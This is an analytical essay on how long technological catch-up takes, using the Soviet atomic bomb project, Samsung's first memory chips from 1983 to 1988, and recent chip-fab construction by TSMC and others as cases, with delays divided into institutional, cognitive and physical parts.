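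The committee could also use labour from the prison camps. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on building the plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948. At the main enrichment plant, also in the Urals, 7,000 prisoners worked on a site that at first had practically no construction machinery. Most of the machines arrived only in 1948 and 1949. Forced labour thus removed the institutional delay of recruiting workers for remote and dangerous sites, and made up for some missing equipment. According to official figures that Holloway cites, the whole project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, about half of them in mining and prospecting.

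It is hard to say how much time this saved. In September 1945 Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years in total at a normal peacetime pace. The crash programme took four years, which suggests a saving of three to six years over ordinary priority. But the estimate was one general's guess, and Groves had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles but did not account for Stalin's ability to sacrifice the needs of an impoverished population without facing unrest.

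The rush to build the bomb harmed many people. The mines also used prison labour, and few of those prisoners went free even after completing their sentences. Reviewing Arkadii Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Holloway (2004) writes that the rush led managers to neglect workers' health and safety and damaged the environment.

There were also limits to how much time fear could save. When the first enrichment units started in 1948, machines broke down and almost no enriched gas reached the end of the plant. The managers brought in German specialists, who could not help. Beria gave the staff three months to fix the problem and told them to prepare for prison if they failed. They replaced motors and other machinery and built a shop to supply dry air, but the product was still not good enough for a bomb. Holloway dates the first highly enriched uranium to 1951 and says the first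 Soviet bomb would have used it if it had been available earlier. Progress at the plants therefore determined both the type of the first bomb and its date.

Gordin thinks the physicists' forecasts came closest because physics was the one factor that terror could not speed up. The case of the enrichment plant suggests that terror could not make people solve start-up problems faster either.

### How much time espionage saved

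The most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British and American projects and passed on their secrets out of conviction. His description of the American bomb reached Moscow around mid-1945, and Kurchatov and Khariton chose to copy the design.

Few sources estimate how much time this saved, and their estimates differ by a factor of three or more. Shamberg reports, from publications he does not name, that using the American design saved a year. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, says that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which is 16 to 40 months after the actual test. It reasons that Soviet physicists had gone much of the way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction before the German invasion, and that they later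 developed the hydrogen bomb independently. These are good reasons to think that they would have succeeded on their own, but weak evidence of when. Gordin gives no figure. He says that the spies obtained significant information, but that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy slowed the project most.

American forecasts from the time give a rough check on Holloway's dates, because none of those Gordin reviews explicitly allowed for Soviet spying. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected other countries to need about five years to build a bomb, or until about 1951. An American intelligence estimate of October 1946, quoted by the CIA, put a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Both forecasts agree with Holloway, but that may not mean much, because the forecasters knew little about Soviet industry and people who said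 "five years" in 1945 often still said it in 1949.

Participants disagree about how much credit the spies deserve, and they have reputations to defend. Former intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that the spies were the true fathers of the Soviet bomb. Khariton acknowledged that the first bomb copied the American one, but he argued that the intelligence was worthless without scientists and an industry able to use it.

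Secrecy reduced the time that espionage saved. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he presented them as promising lines of research, and the physicists worked out the results again. Khariton's group had to check Fuchs's description of the bomb because it might have been false. Even with the description, the group needed about three and a half years to finish the design, including roughly a year when the weapons laboratory was mostly a building site.

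### Whether the plants set the date

In the American project, Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb test came 31 months later. The Soviet Union took 32 months from its first reactor to its first test. It was 49 months behind the United States at both points, so a detailed description of the finished product did not help it narrow the gap between them. Measured from the start of each main effort, the Soviet project took about 48 months and the American one about 42, a difference of nearly 15 percent. By contrast, Mansfield's corporate imitators took on average 70 percent of the innovator's time.

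This is what one would expect if plants and materials were the main constraint. But the war had devastated the Soviet Union, and its industrial base was much smaller than the American one. Stolen knowledge could have saved the country a good deal of time, which it then lost because its economy was weaker.

Better evidence comes from the bomb that Soviet scientists designed themselves. They began experimental work on it in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 four of them reported calculations and experiments showing that it was better than the American design. They tested it on 24 September 1951. According to Khariton and a co-author, it weighed nearly half as much as the Soviet copy of the American bomb and was twice as powerful. They also say that making the copy had slowed this work down. Although their colleagues had other ideas, Kurchatov and Khariton had used the copy first because the American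 design was known to work and the consequences of a failed test would have been severe.

A lack of ideas was therefore probably not delaying the project by the time the plutonium was ready. The 1951 test cannot show where the same scientists would have been without Fuchs, because by then they had spent several years checking the American bomb in detail, and a successful test of the copy had confirmed much of what they thought they knew.

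Even an instant design would not have brought the test forward, because the plants did not have the plutonium parts ready until August 1949. Having plutonium from the first day would have saved at most seven months, because the designers did not solve their problems until January 1949. They might have worked faster if the plutonium had been available, but they had already missed their original deadline by more than a year under considerable pressure. Physical work filled most of the 49 months, yet removing it alone would have shortened that time by less than a fifth.

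The physical months may have depended partly on understanding, because the stolen material covered more than the bomb. In July 1943 Kurchatov listed 237 reports from the United States, of which only 10 were about developing a bomb. Another 55 were about the chemistry of uranium, including how to make the pure metal, and well over 100 were about reactors and methods of enrichment. Soviet specialists later boasted that they had solved the production of uranium metal in 6 months, compared with 23 in the United States. German experts helped, and the American reports may have helped too. If they did, espionage shortened a stage that is counted as mostly physical in a time budget. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let his project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

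Intelligence also let the weapons laboratory start on a workable design while the reactors were still under construction. Fuchs supplied facts about plutonium that Soviet physicists could not yet measure because they had no samples. Without those facts, the designers might have pursued an unworkable design and discovered the mistake only when they had plutonium to study, with the plants already nearing completion.

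The argument is weaker for the choice between production routes. The Soviet Union pursued plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time, as the Americans had, so it did not avoid the expense of a second route. The managers of the enrichment programme chose their main method because of a report that the US government had published in 1945. They knew the method worked, but they still had years of trouble in the plant.

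If copying the design saved one year of design work, an original design would have been ready in January 1950, and the test would have come 5 to 12 months later than it did, depending on how much testing had to follow. Holloway's dates imply a delay of 16 to 40 months. For a delay that long, the spies must have saved much more than a year of design work or contributed substantially to the reactors and plants. In the second case, stolen knowledge had already shortened the 31 to 48 months attributed to physical work by preventing some mistakes, and a project without spies would have spent longer building and repairing its plants.

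## Samsung's first memory chips, 1983 to 1988

The Soviet project needed only one working device, but a chip maker also has to produce in volume and make a profit. Samsung, a Korean conglomerate, had a working memory chip nine months after deciding to make one, but needed nearly five years to earn a profit from the business.

The chip was a 64-kilobit DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the type of chip a computer uses as its working memory. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away, so the computer has to keep rewriting it. A 64K chip holds 65,536 bits, enough for about four typed pages, and each later generation (256K, 1M, 4M) held four times as much as the one before. American firms led the early business, but Japanese makers took the largest share of the world market in the 64K generation, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. *Trade Politics and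 the Semiconductor Industry* dates their domination of DRAM to 1982–83.

Samsung chose DRAM partly because the design was easy. S. Ran Kim (1997), in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry*, lists Samsung's reasons: the market was large, Japanese latecomers had already succeeded in it, and the circuits were simple enough that a firm that mastered production could compete. Samsung did not seriously consider microprocessors. The cognitive part of the delay was therefore small for DRAM, and Samsung's experience is a poor guide to how long catch-up takes in chips that are hard to design.

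### The fast version

Newspapers and business schools describe Samsung's entry into memory chips as a feat of speed. IMD's teaching case *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd. (B)* says that the company acquired the technology and built its first plant in less than a year. Asia Business Daily's *[Chip Talk] Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* says that construction took six months instead of the usual two to three years, and that Samsung narrowed its gap with the leaders from ten years to four.

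The dates are well supported. Kim dates the decision by Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, to February 1983 and the working chip to November. Okuyama (奥山, 2014), in *半導体の歴史*, a Japanese history of semiconductors that draws on Lee's memoir, adds that Lee announced the plan on 15 March and that construction of the fab ran from 12 September to the end of March 1984. Builders worked day and night, with no break at New Year. Okuyama's total of 200,000 workers is presumably in person-days, which would mean about 1,000 people on the site at a time. The yield reached 51 percent in the fourth month and 75 percent in September, which was comparable to Japanese makers' yields.

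The comparisons are less certain. Okuyama gives 18 months as the usual construction time in Japan and the United States, which makes Samsung three times as fast rather than four to six times. Samsung (2012) says in its own history that it introduced "the industry's first" 256K chip three months after the 64K, although it also names Intel, Fujitsu and NEC as producers. Kim and Okuyama both put Samsung's 256K chip about a year after the 64K. The Korean government may have caused some of the confusion, because it feared a trade dispute with the United States and, according to Kim, persuaded Samsung to delay announcing the 256K chip by a year.

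### Nine years of simpler chips

By 1983 Samsung had been in the chip business for nine years. In 1974 the start-up Korea Semiconductor built a small fab in Korea. According to SemiWiki, one of its parent companies was an American firm that had designed a chip for digital watches and made it on a small production line in California. The start-up soon ran short of money. Lee's son, Lee Kun-hee, bought half of it with his own money because his father doubted the business, and Samsung bought the other half in 1977.

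The fab had poor equipment and kept losing money, though Lee Kun-hee travelled to Silicon Valley some fifty times to find people and get help. He also offered the American chip maker Fairchild 30 percent of the company in return for 64K DRAM technology. According to Okuyama, the plan failed because Samsung's technical level was too low for the work. Lee's father then sent in a manager from the television business, who merged two plants into one and concentrated on watch chips. Samsung eventually won 60 percent of the world market for these chips, and the chip business became profitable.

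These years help explain how Samsung produced a working 64K chip in nine months in 1983. The chip was working more than four months before the new fab was finished, so Samsung must have made it somewhere else, presumably on the lines it had been running since the 1970s. By then it also had engineers who could make use of a licence, which it apparently lacked when it approached Fairchild. Measured from the purchase in 1974, the working chip took about nine years instead of nine months.

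### Falling prices and a narrowing gap

Samsung entered the market with its 64K chip in September 1984. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to about 30 cents in mid-1985, because demand from American computer makers had weakened and Japanese producers were cutting prices aggressively. By the end of 1986, Samsung's memory business had accumulated losses of around 200 billion won, or about $250 million. Kim dates the market's recovery to mid-1987 at the earliest.

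Meanwhile Samsung was catching up technically. The gaps in the table are rough, since the sources do not always compare the same events.

| Generation | Samsung's working chip | Gap behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | November 1983 | 3 to 4 years |
| 256K | October to December 1984 | 2 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | 1 to 2 years |
| 4M | February 1988 | 6 months to 1 year |

The Korea Times (2009) puts the gap for the 64K chip at three years, while Asia Business Daily puts it at four. The gap for the 256K and the lower figures for the 1M and 4M come from a blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor (2009)*. Kim also gives six months for the 4M, but took the figure from Samsung. The higher figures for the 1M and 4M come from *Institutions and knowledge* (Kenney, 1998), which dates both chips by joint research projects that finished later. Kim dates the 1M chip to 1985, while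 Samsung (2012) dates it to 1986, a year after Toshiba's.

All these dates are for working chips, and volume production could come much later. Samsung had a working 4M chip in February 1988 but did not begin mass production until late 1989.

The price of 256K chips rose sharply after the end of 1987, and in 1988 Samsung's chip business made a profit of 320 billion won. That was more than the whole Samsung group had earned in 1987, and Kim reports that it recovered five years of investment. According to Shin (2015), Samsung became the largest memory producer in 1993, ten years after Lee's decision.

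### Two time budgets

The budget for a working chip covers the nine months from February to November 1983.

| Period | What the project was waiting for | Months | Institutional | Cognitive | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 1983 | Final plans and the announcement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| March to November 1983 | Licences, staff and a working chip | 8 | 0–2 | 2–8 | 0–4 |
| Total | | 9 | 1–3 | 2–8 | 0–4 |

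The months counted as physical were spent waiting for trial batches. Okuyama thinks Samsung got the 256K chip right in its first one or two batches. If the 64K chip also took one or two, at about two months each, the wait was two to four months. The upper cognitive figure counts all of that wait as learning. The two months for negotiating licences and hiring are a guess.

The second budget ends in December 1987, when the price rise began to make Samsung a profitable producer.

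| Period | What the project was waiting for | Months | Institutional | Cognitive | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to September 1983 | Site, finance and plans for the fab | 7 | 3–7 | 0–4 | 0 |
| September 1983 to March 1984 | Construction | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| March to September 1984 | Acceptable yield (production ramp) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| September 1984 to June 1987 | A price above cost | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
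| June to December 1987 | Lower costs, more output or still higher prices | 6 | 0–6 | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Total | | 58 | 36–46 | 0–10 | 12–18 |

The cognitive part makes up 22 to 89 percent of the first budget and at most 17 percent of the second. The institutional part rises from at most a third to between 62 and 79 percent. The second table does not include the work on the chip itself because it overlapped with the construction of the fab, which took longer.

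Most of this shift depends on how the 33 months of low prices are classified. They count as institutional because Samsung could get through them only with financing, and because trade politics helped to end them. Without those months, 25 remain, of which 12 to 18, or roughly half to three quarters, were physical and no more than 10 were cognitive.

A better manufacturing process might have let Samsung earn money earlier, but probably not on the 64K chip, because even the leading producers were in trouble when it sold for 30 cents. Most American firms left the DRAM market in the mid-1980s, and the US government concluded that Japanese 64K chips had damaged the American industry.

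The scholar Linsu Kim, whose work Kenney cites, saw the accumulation of knowledge as the central reason for Korea's industrial success. The cognitive part of Samsung's delay could still be small, because the company did much of its learning while it waited for prices to recover. It developed the 256K and 1M chips in those years, and without them it would have had little to sell in the recovery.

### What the licence and the night shifts saved

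Samsung bought the designs for its 64K and 256K chips from Micron Technology, then a small company in Idaho, and process technology from Sharp in Japan. It set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley to develop products and train staff, and recruited Korean-born engineers working in America. It also paid high salaries to specialists from Toshiba and Hitachi, and according to the Korea Times, other specialists from these companies quietly moonlighted for it. Equipment vendors provided a good deal of know-how too, since they installed the machines and taught buyers how to use them. Okuyama compares Samsung to someone walking through a tunnel that chip developers in America and Japan had already dug through rock.

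A licensed design does not supply everything needed to make working chips. According to ETRI, South Korea's electronics research institute, when a Korean state institute made its first memory chip from a bought design and a partly bought process, only 8 percent of the chips worked. Licensing also cost Samsung money later. By the 1990s, Korean firms were paying more than a tenth of the value of their chip production in royalties to American companies.

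No foreign firm would sell Samsung a design for the 1M chip, so its development time gives a rough idea of how much time licensing had saved on the 64K. Samsung took about 21 months to get from a working 256K chip to a working 1M chip, compared with 9 months for the licensed 64K. The licence may therefore have saved about a year. This estimate could be too high because the 1M was a much harder chip to develop, or too low because Samsung had more experience by then.

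If a normal fab took 18 months to build, night work saved 11 or 12. Volume production needed both a design and a building, so these two savings do not add up to two years. The table shows the earliest month production could have begun.

| | Fab built in 6 months | Fab built in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed design | March 1984 | March 1985 |
| Own design, a year later | November 1984 | March 1985 |

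Together, the licence and building at night saved twelve months. Building at night alone would have saved only four, and the licence alone would have saved nothing, because at the normal building speed the fab would not have been ready before March 1985.

Neither seems to have brought the first profit much closer. Even in the slowest combination, Samsung would have been producing 64K chips more than two years before prices recovered. The profit came from 256K chips made in a second fab, which Samsung began building in August 1984 and finished the following March. If both fabs had taken 18 months, with the same pause between them, the second would have opened early in 1987 and reached good yields around the middle of the year, just in time for the price recovery. But Samsung would then have had to decide on the second fab in the summer of 1985, when the price was 30 cents, and might well have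 decided against it. Building fast may have mattered mostly because it meant Samsung had committed itself before the price fell that low.

Hyundai, another Korean conglomerate, had a slower start. It founded its electronics company in 1983 and chose a different kind of memory, SRAM, to avoid competing with Japanese firms. SRAM was harder to make, and faults in Hyundai's own design kept yields unsatisfactory until the end of 1985, more than a year after Samsung's first fab was running well. Hyundai then switched to DRAM and licensed designs from a small American company, Vitelic. Most of the designs failed in mass production, and the yield on the 256K chip stayed below 30 percent. Hyundai learned the manufacturing process largely by making 256K chips under contract for Texas Instruments. Yet its chip business first became profitable in 1988, perhaps the same year as Samsung's and at most about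 a year later.

Its mistakes were expensive, and it ended the decade a smaller and technically weaker producer than Samsung. But although Samsung made working chips more than a year earlier, it became profitable only slightly sooner.

### How the group carried the losses

In 1984 and 1985 the chip business needed investment equal to three times its sales. The money came from Samsung's telecommunications division and from Samsung Electronics, which made televisions and household appliances at a profit. The group's central office could move cash and its best engineers between companies without persuading a bank or outside shareholders.

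Without that ability, the second budget would probably have no end date. Korea Semiconductor made working chips in the 1970s but ran out of capital. Micron did badly enough in 1986 that Samsung bought 3.1 percent of it for $5 million. Hyundai's founder allowed for five years of losses from the start, and the business lost money in all five.

The accumulated loss of 200 billion won was about three quarters of the whole group's profit in 1987. That comparison suggests Samsung could have gone on for some time, but it also had to pay for new fabs. An executive told the Korea Times that Lee's push for a third line, to make 1M chips, met severe criticism inside the company. One Korean study that Kim cites says the finances reached a very risky point before the recovery.

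The government gave Samsung little direct help with DRAM before 1986, when it agreed to pay for about half of a joint project on the 4M chip. Its earlier policies mattered more. In the 1970s it had steered cheap loans to large firms that invested in heavy industry and exported, which helped a few conglomerates grow big enough to absorb losses on this scale.

### The trade agreement and other luck

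In June 1985, according to the newspaper column *Complacency is the biggest enemy*, Micron filed a complaint accusing Japanese companies of dumping 64K chips in America (selling them too cheaply). The dispute led to the US–Japan Semiconductor Trade Agreement, which the two governments signed in September 1986, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Japan promised to prevent dumping and to open its market to foreign chips. Micron, which had sold Samsung its first designs, thus helped bring about an agreement that restrained Samsung's strongest competitors.

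Prices did not jump when the agreement was signed. In March 1987 the United States announced retaliatory duties because it thought Japanese firms were still dumping, and Japan then promised to raise prices by cutting production. American computer makers were buying more memory at the same time, and the 256K chip became scarce. The Los Angeles Times article *A New Force in Chip Wars* calls South Korea a key beneficiary of the agreement. Some American customers complained that higher chip costs had devastated them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Chip Pact Backfires on U.S. Industry* (1988).

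The agreement's effect on prices is hard to separate from that of the recovery in demand. The sequence of events suggests the production cuts mattered, but a growing computer industry would have pushed prices up somewhat anyway. Kim says the opportunity came by chance. Samsung could take it only because it had kept building and developing through the slump. Goldstar, the third large Korean chip maker, had mostly stayed out of DRAM to limit its risks, and decided to enter in 1989 after seeing Samsung's profits.

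Bad luck also lengthened the wait for profit. The price of memory chips fell by 90% within a year of Samsung's entry, just after its first fab had reached a good yield. If the price had stayed near $3, the business might have become profitable in late 1984 or 1985, and the delay would have been perhaps two years instead of nearly five. If the slump had lasted until 1990, Samsung might have given up. The engineering would have been much the same in both cases.

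Being behind may have helped Samsung. Japanese and American makers moved on to the 1M chip, which left a shortage of the 256K. Lee Kun-hee, who had taken over after his father's death in November 1987, chose to make as many of the older chips as he could, and by July 1988 Samsung was producing 7 million a month. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Samsung would begin mass production of its 1M chip only in early 1989, but Kim and Samsung date the start to 1987, and Kim counts the 1M among the export successes of 1988. If the newspaper was right, Samsung earned nearly all of its record 1988 profit from a product that the leading makers were abandoning.

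## Building a chip plant when the process is already known

Samsung had to learn how to make memory chips while it was building its first fab. A company that builds a plant abroad for a chip it already makes has much less to learn, because it has the recipe, the list of machines and engineers who have run them for years. Building the plant is still a form of catch-up for the host country, but most of the cognitive part is already done, so the project's length gives some idea of how long the physical and institutional parts take on their own.

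A chip plant takes years to build even when the process is already known. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with no shortcuts. He was answering an analyst's question about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk is planning, so he had a reason to make the business sound difficult. Musk hopes to reach volume production in the second half of 2028 but admits that the date is very uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

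### How a fab is built and started

*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) divides TSMC's construction work into three phases. Contractors first build the foundation, steel frame and outer walls, then install the cleanroom, piping, and electrical and mechanical systems, and finally connect the production machines. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports, using figures from the engineering firm Exyte, that a modern fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work. It may hold 2,000 machines with about 50 connections each, or about 100,000 in total.

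Engineers then qualify the plant by adjusting each machine until its results match the specification, running trial wafers through the whole sequence, and testing the finished chips for yield and reliability. Customers usually run their own tests before accepting chips from a new plant. Output then rises as more machines arrive and the engineers fix faults.

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same kinds of machine many times. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association put the average time to process a wafer at about 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If engineers have to see a finished wafer before they know whether a change worked, each learning cycle takes that long. At 14 to 20 weeks per cycle, Wei's one to two years of ramp would leave room for roughly three to seven cycles in a row. Engineers can learn some things sooner by measuring unfinished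 wafers or by sending a trial batch to the front of every queue.

### What the construction times of 635 fabs show

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used an industry database to time 635 fabs that companies built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production started 682 days after construction began.

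| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| The Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) gives 736 days as the average time to build a fab in the United States, but that figure covers all of the Americas. The average for the United States alone seems to be about 720 days. TrendForce reports about 675 days for U.S. fabs built in the 1990s and 2000s, and VerWey reports 918 days for those built in the 2010s.

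If the physical work takes equally long everywhere and Japan's average contains no institutional delay, the 152 days longer that construction takes in the Americas than in Japan, about 21 percent of the American total, would be institutional. VerWey blames permits for part of the American slowness.

Southeast Asia is a problem for this inference. It is the slowest region in VerWey's data, at an average of 781 days, yet Exyte ranks Singapore and Malaysia just behind Taiwan for speed, and VerWey describes how Singapore offers chip companies plots that already have power and roads. Slow officials are therefore unlikely to explain the region's average. The averages must also depend on what companies built in each region and when.

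The ranking changes when only very large fabs are compared. Among fabs that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, construction took an average of 655 days in China, 664 in South Korea, 666 in Japan and 731 in Taiwan. Japan was 117 days faster than China across all fabs, but 11 days slower for these very large ones, so some of its apparent speed probably comes from the kinds of fab it built. The samples are small, with 32 very large fabs in China and seven in Japan. The United States built none, so very large fabs cannot explain its high average.

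Comparing fabs from the same decade removes some of the differences in technology. In the 1990s, American fabs took an average of 665 days and Taiwanese fabs 610, a gap of 55 days. In the 2010s, the averages were 918 and 642, a gap of 276 days, or 30 percent of the American time. The 2010s gap suggests a larger institutional part of the delay than the comparison with Japan does.

But companies built only 22 new fabs in the United States in the 2010s, so one or two unusual projects could distort the average. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, decided in 2014 to leave it empty because it did not need the capacity, and started production there only in 2020. If the database counts this as a single project of about nine years, the other 21 fabs averaged about 805 days, and Fab 42 accounts for more than 100 days of the 276-day gap. Intel's pause was a business decision, which makes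 it institutional in the sense used here, but faster permits would not have shortened it.

### The time before construction starts

VerWey's clock starts with construction, so it leaves out most of the time that companies spend on permits. Exyte's estimates include it.

| Region | Months before construction | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
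| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

On these figures, an American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one, which is half the American total. Eight of those months come before construction and would not appear in VerWey's data. The other 11 come during construction, and Exyte attributes them partly to Taiwanese crews working around the clock, as Samsung's did in 1983. Exyte also says that Taiwanese builders need less detailed drawings because they have built so many fabs. That part of their advantage is tacit knowledge and has little to do with regulation.

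Exyte's construction times seem to end when the building is ready, while VerWey's continue until production. Subtracting one from the other leaves about six months in the United States and eight in Taiwan for installing the machines and starting them up. The two sets of figures cover different fabs, so the two-month difference means little. But the figures don't suggest that American fabs were slower at this stage, and most of the gap seems to come from permits and building work.

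CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* reports an estimate of 12 to 18 months for permits for larger fabs, which is close to Exyte's 14. A much longer figure in the debate on permits is 4.5 years, the average length of a federal environmental impact review in the 2010s. It is less relevant because it comes from 1,276 reviews of projects of all kinds, and most fabs never needed such a review. Subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 created a risk that fabs would fall under the same rules, but Congress later exempted some of them.

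The estimated institutional share of an American fab's time is 21, 30 or 50 percent, depending on the comparison. All three figures could be too low, because the faster country must also have lost some time to institutions. They could also be too high if the American fabs were harder to build.

### Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC built its first fabs in Arizona and in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, at nearly the same time. Comparing them avoids differences between companies, although the two fabs run different processes. Process names are in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation.

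| | Arizona, first fab | Kumamoto, first fab |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | November 2021 |
| Start of construction | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| Volume production | October to December 2024 | December 2024 |
| Months from announcement to construction | 11 | 5 |
| Months from construction to volume production | 42–44 | 32 |
| Total months | 53–55 | 37 |
| Processes | 5 and 4 nm | 28 to 22 and 16 to 12 nm |

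The intervals for Kumamoto come from a Korean report, Head Topics' *구마모토 JASM 공장 성공 요인과 지하수 분쟁, 향후 과제 분석*, which attributes much of the speed to the local government. Nine days after TSMC announced the plant, the prefecture set up a special office for the chip industry. Officials also cut the procedure for changing the land's use from more than a year to four months. The regional power company had started studying the plant's electricity needs before the announcement. The region already had about 200 chip-related companies, including Sony, the plant's main customer.

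In Arizona, TSMC could not find enough skilled people to install its advanced machines, and it had disputes with workers over safety and management, according to Fortune (2024). It reached an agreement with the construction unions at the end of 2023. Patel and colleagues estimate that permits also take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the law sets a time limit for some of them.

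TSMC planned to start full production in Arizona in 2024, but later announced a delay to 2025 because of the labour problems. In October 2024 Wei still expected volume production to begin early in 2025. In January 2026, however, he said it had begun in the last quarter of 2024, according to a copy of his remarks on SemiWiki. The delay therefore seems to have been several months rather than the widely reported year, though this depends on how many wafers count as volume production.

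Arizona took 16 to 18 months longer than Kumamoto, but not all of the difference was institutional. Kumamoto's 28 nm process was more than a decade old when production started there. Arizona's 5 and 4 nm processes need more steps, which lengthen each learning cycle, and machines that Kumamoto did not have, including extreme ultraviolet lithography systems that each fill 40 freight containers. The six months that Kumamoto saved before construction are easier to attribute to institutions than the 10 to 12 months it saved afterwards.

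Kumamoto was also slow by the standards of VerWey's data, taking about 970 days from the start of construction to volume production, two thirds longer than the Japanese average of 584. Part of the difference may be that the database counts time to first production of any kind. But even the plant's opening, in February 2024, came about 670 days after construction began.

The second fabs at the two sites make a better comparison because both will use a 3 nm process, and here Japan has no advantage. TSMC announced Arizona's second fab in December 2022 and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, 55 to 57 months later. It announced Kumamoto's second fab in February 2024. *熊本二廠 台積3奈米製程獲准*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives December 2028 as the expected start of production, which would be 58 months after the announcement.

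Neither project kept to its original plan, however. TSMC first planned to make older chips in Kumamoto's second fab, then switched to 3 nm in February 2026. An earthquake later delayed the work slightly. Arizona's second fab was first due in 2026, then in 2027 or 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC moved the date forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. If TSMC could move the date forward at its customers' request, the old schedule must have included time that the physical work did not need.

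The choice of end point matters here too. Arizona's first fab made a profit of about $140 million in the second quarter of 2025, about half a year after it began volume production. Kumamoto had broken even by mid-2026, according to Taiwan's economy minister, quoted in *突破地震陰霾！龔明鑫曝JASM熊本二廠進度順利 台日雙邊貿易逾848億美元* (張, 2026). Arizona therefore took at most 61 months to reach its first profit, and Kumamoto at most 56. On this measure the gap shrinks from 16–18 months to about five, presumably because demand was much stronger for advanced chips than for the older kinds Kumamoto makes.

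### How good Arizona's early yields were

Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said in an October 2024 webinar that the yield in Arizona was 4 percent better than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. Other accounts put the difference at about four percentage points, which is a slightly different claim. TSMC has not published the yields.

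If Cassidy was right, a new plant with many inexperienced workers had overtaken the company's best plants before it reached volume production. Wccftech's *TSMC Achieves 4 Percent Higher Yields For US Made Chips* points out that the figure probably came from trial production. Patel and colleagues add that Taiwan had been making 4 nm chips in volume for more than two years, so engineers had tuned the process before moving it to Arizona. They also note that most of Arizona's early chips measured only about 100 square millimetres, while one Taiwanese plant was making graphics processors of nearly 800.

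Chip size can easily produce a larger difference than four points. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and a chip works only if none lands on it:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 100 square millimetres has a yield of 90 percent and a chip of 800 square millimetres has a yield of 45 percent. Cassidy did say he was comparing similar plants, and TSMC may have corrected for chip size. Without the underlying numbers, we can conclude at most that Arizona's early yields were about as good as Taiwan's.

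Later evidence supports this more modest claim. In 2026, a Taiwanese official said that mass production in Arizona had succeeded on the first try, according to TrendForce. At the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, Apple's Tim Cook said that the site would make more than 100 million advanced chips for Apple products in 2026, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Officials and customers have reason to be polite in public, but a plant with poor yields could hardly supply that many chips.

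The timing also suggests that little was left to learn. TSMC began running trial wafers in Arizona in April 2024 and reached volume production six to eight months later. A wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks, so there was time for only about two learning cycles in a row. The chip generations that Shang-Yi Chiang developed at TSMC in the 1990s needed about six.

### How a working process is copied

A company that moves a process to a new plant does not know which details of the old plant matter. Intel handles this with a method it calls Copy Exactly. Its engineers develop a process in one fab and then reproduce in the others everything that might affect the result, down to the model of each machine, its settings and the pipes that feed it. They compare the plants' machines first, then their partly finished wafers, and finally the yield and reliability of their chips. An engineer who wants to improve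 something in one plant has to get approval to change it in all of them.

The method lets a new plant copy details without anyone having to discover why they matter. If a bend in a pipe affects the yield, the new plant gets the same bend. Plants give up local improvements, at least for a time. This can be worthwhile during a ramp because, in Terwiesch and Xu's model, each change makes earlier learning obsolete.

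Statistical evidence also favours copying. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by Nile Hatch and David Mowery, found that companies introduced new processes more successfully when the development and production plants had the same equipment and were close together. TSMC, for example, starts its newest processes in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research and development, Wei said in April 2026.

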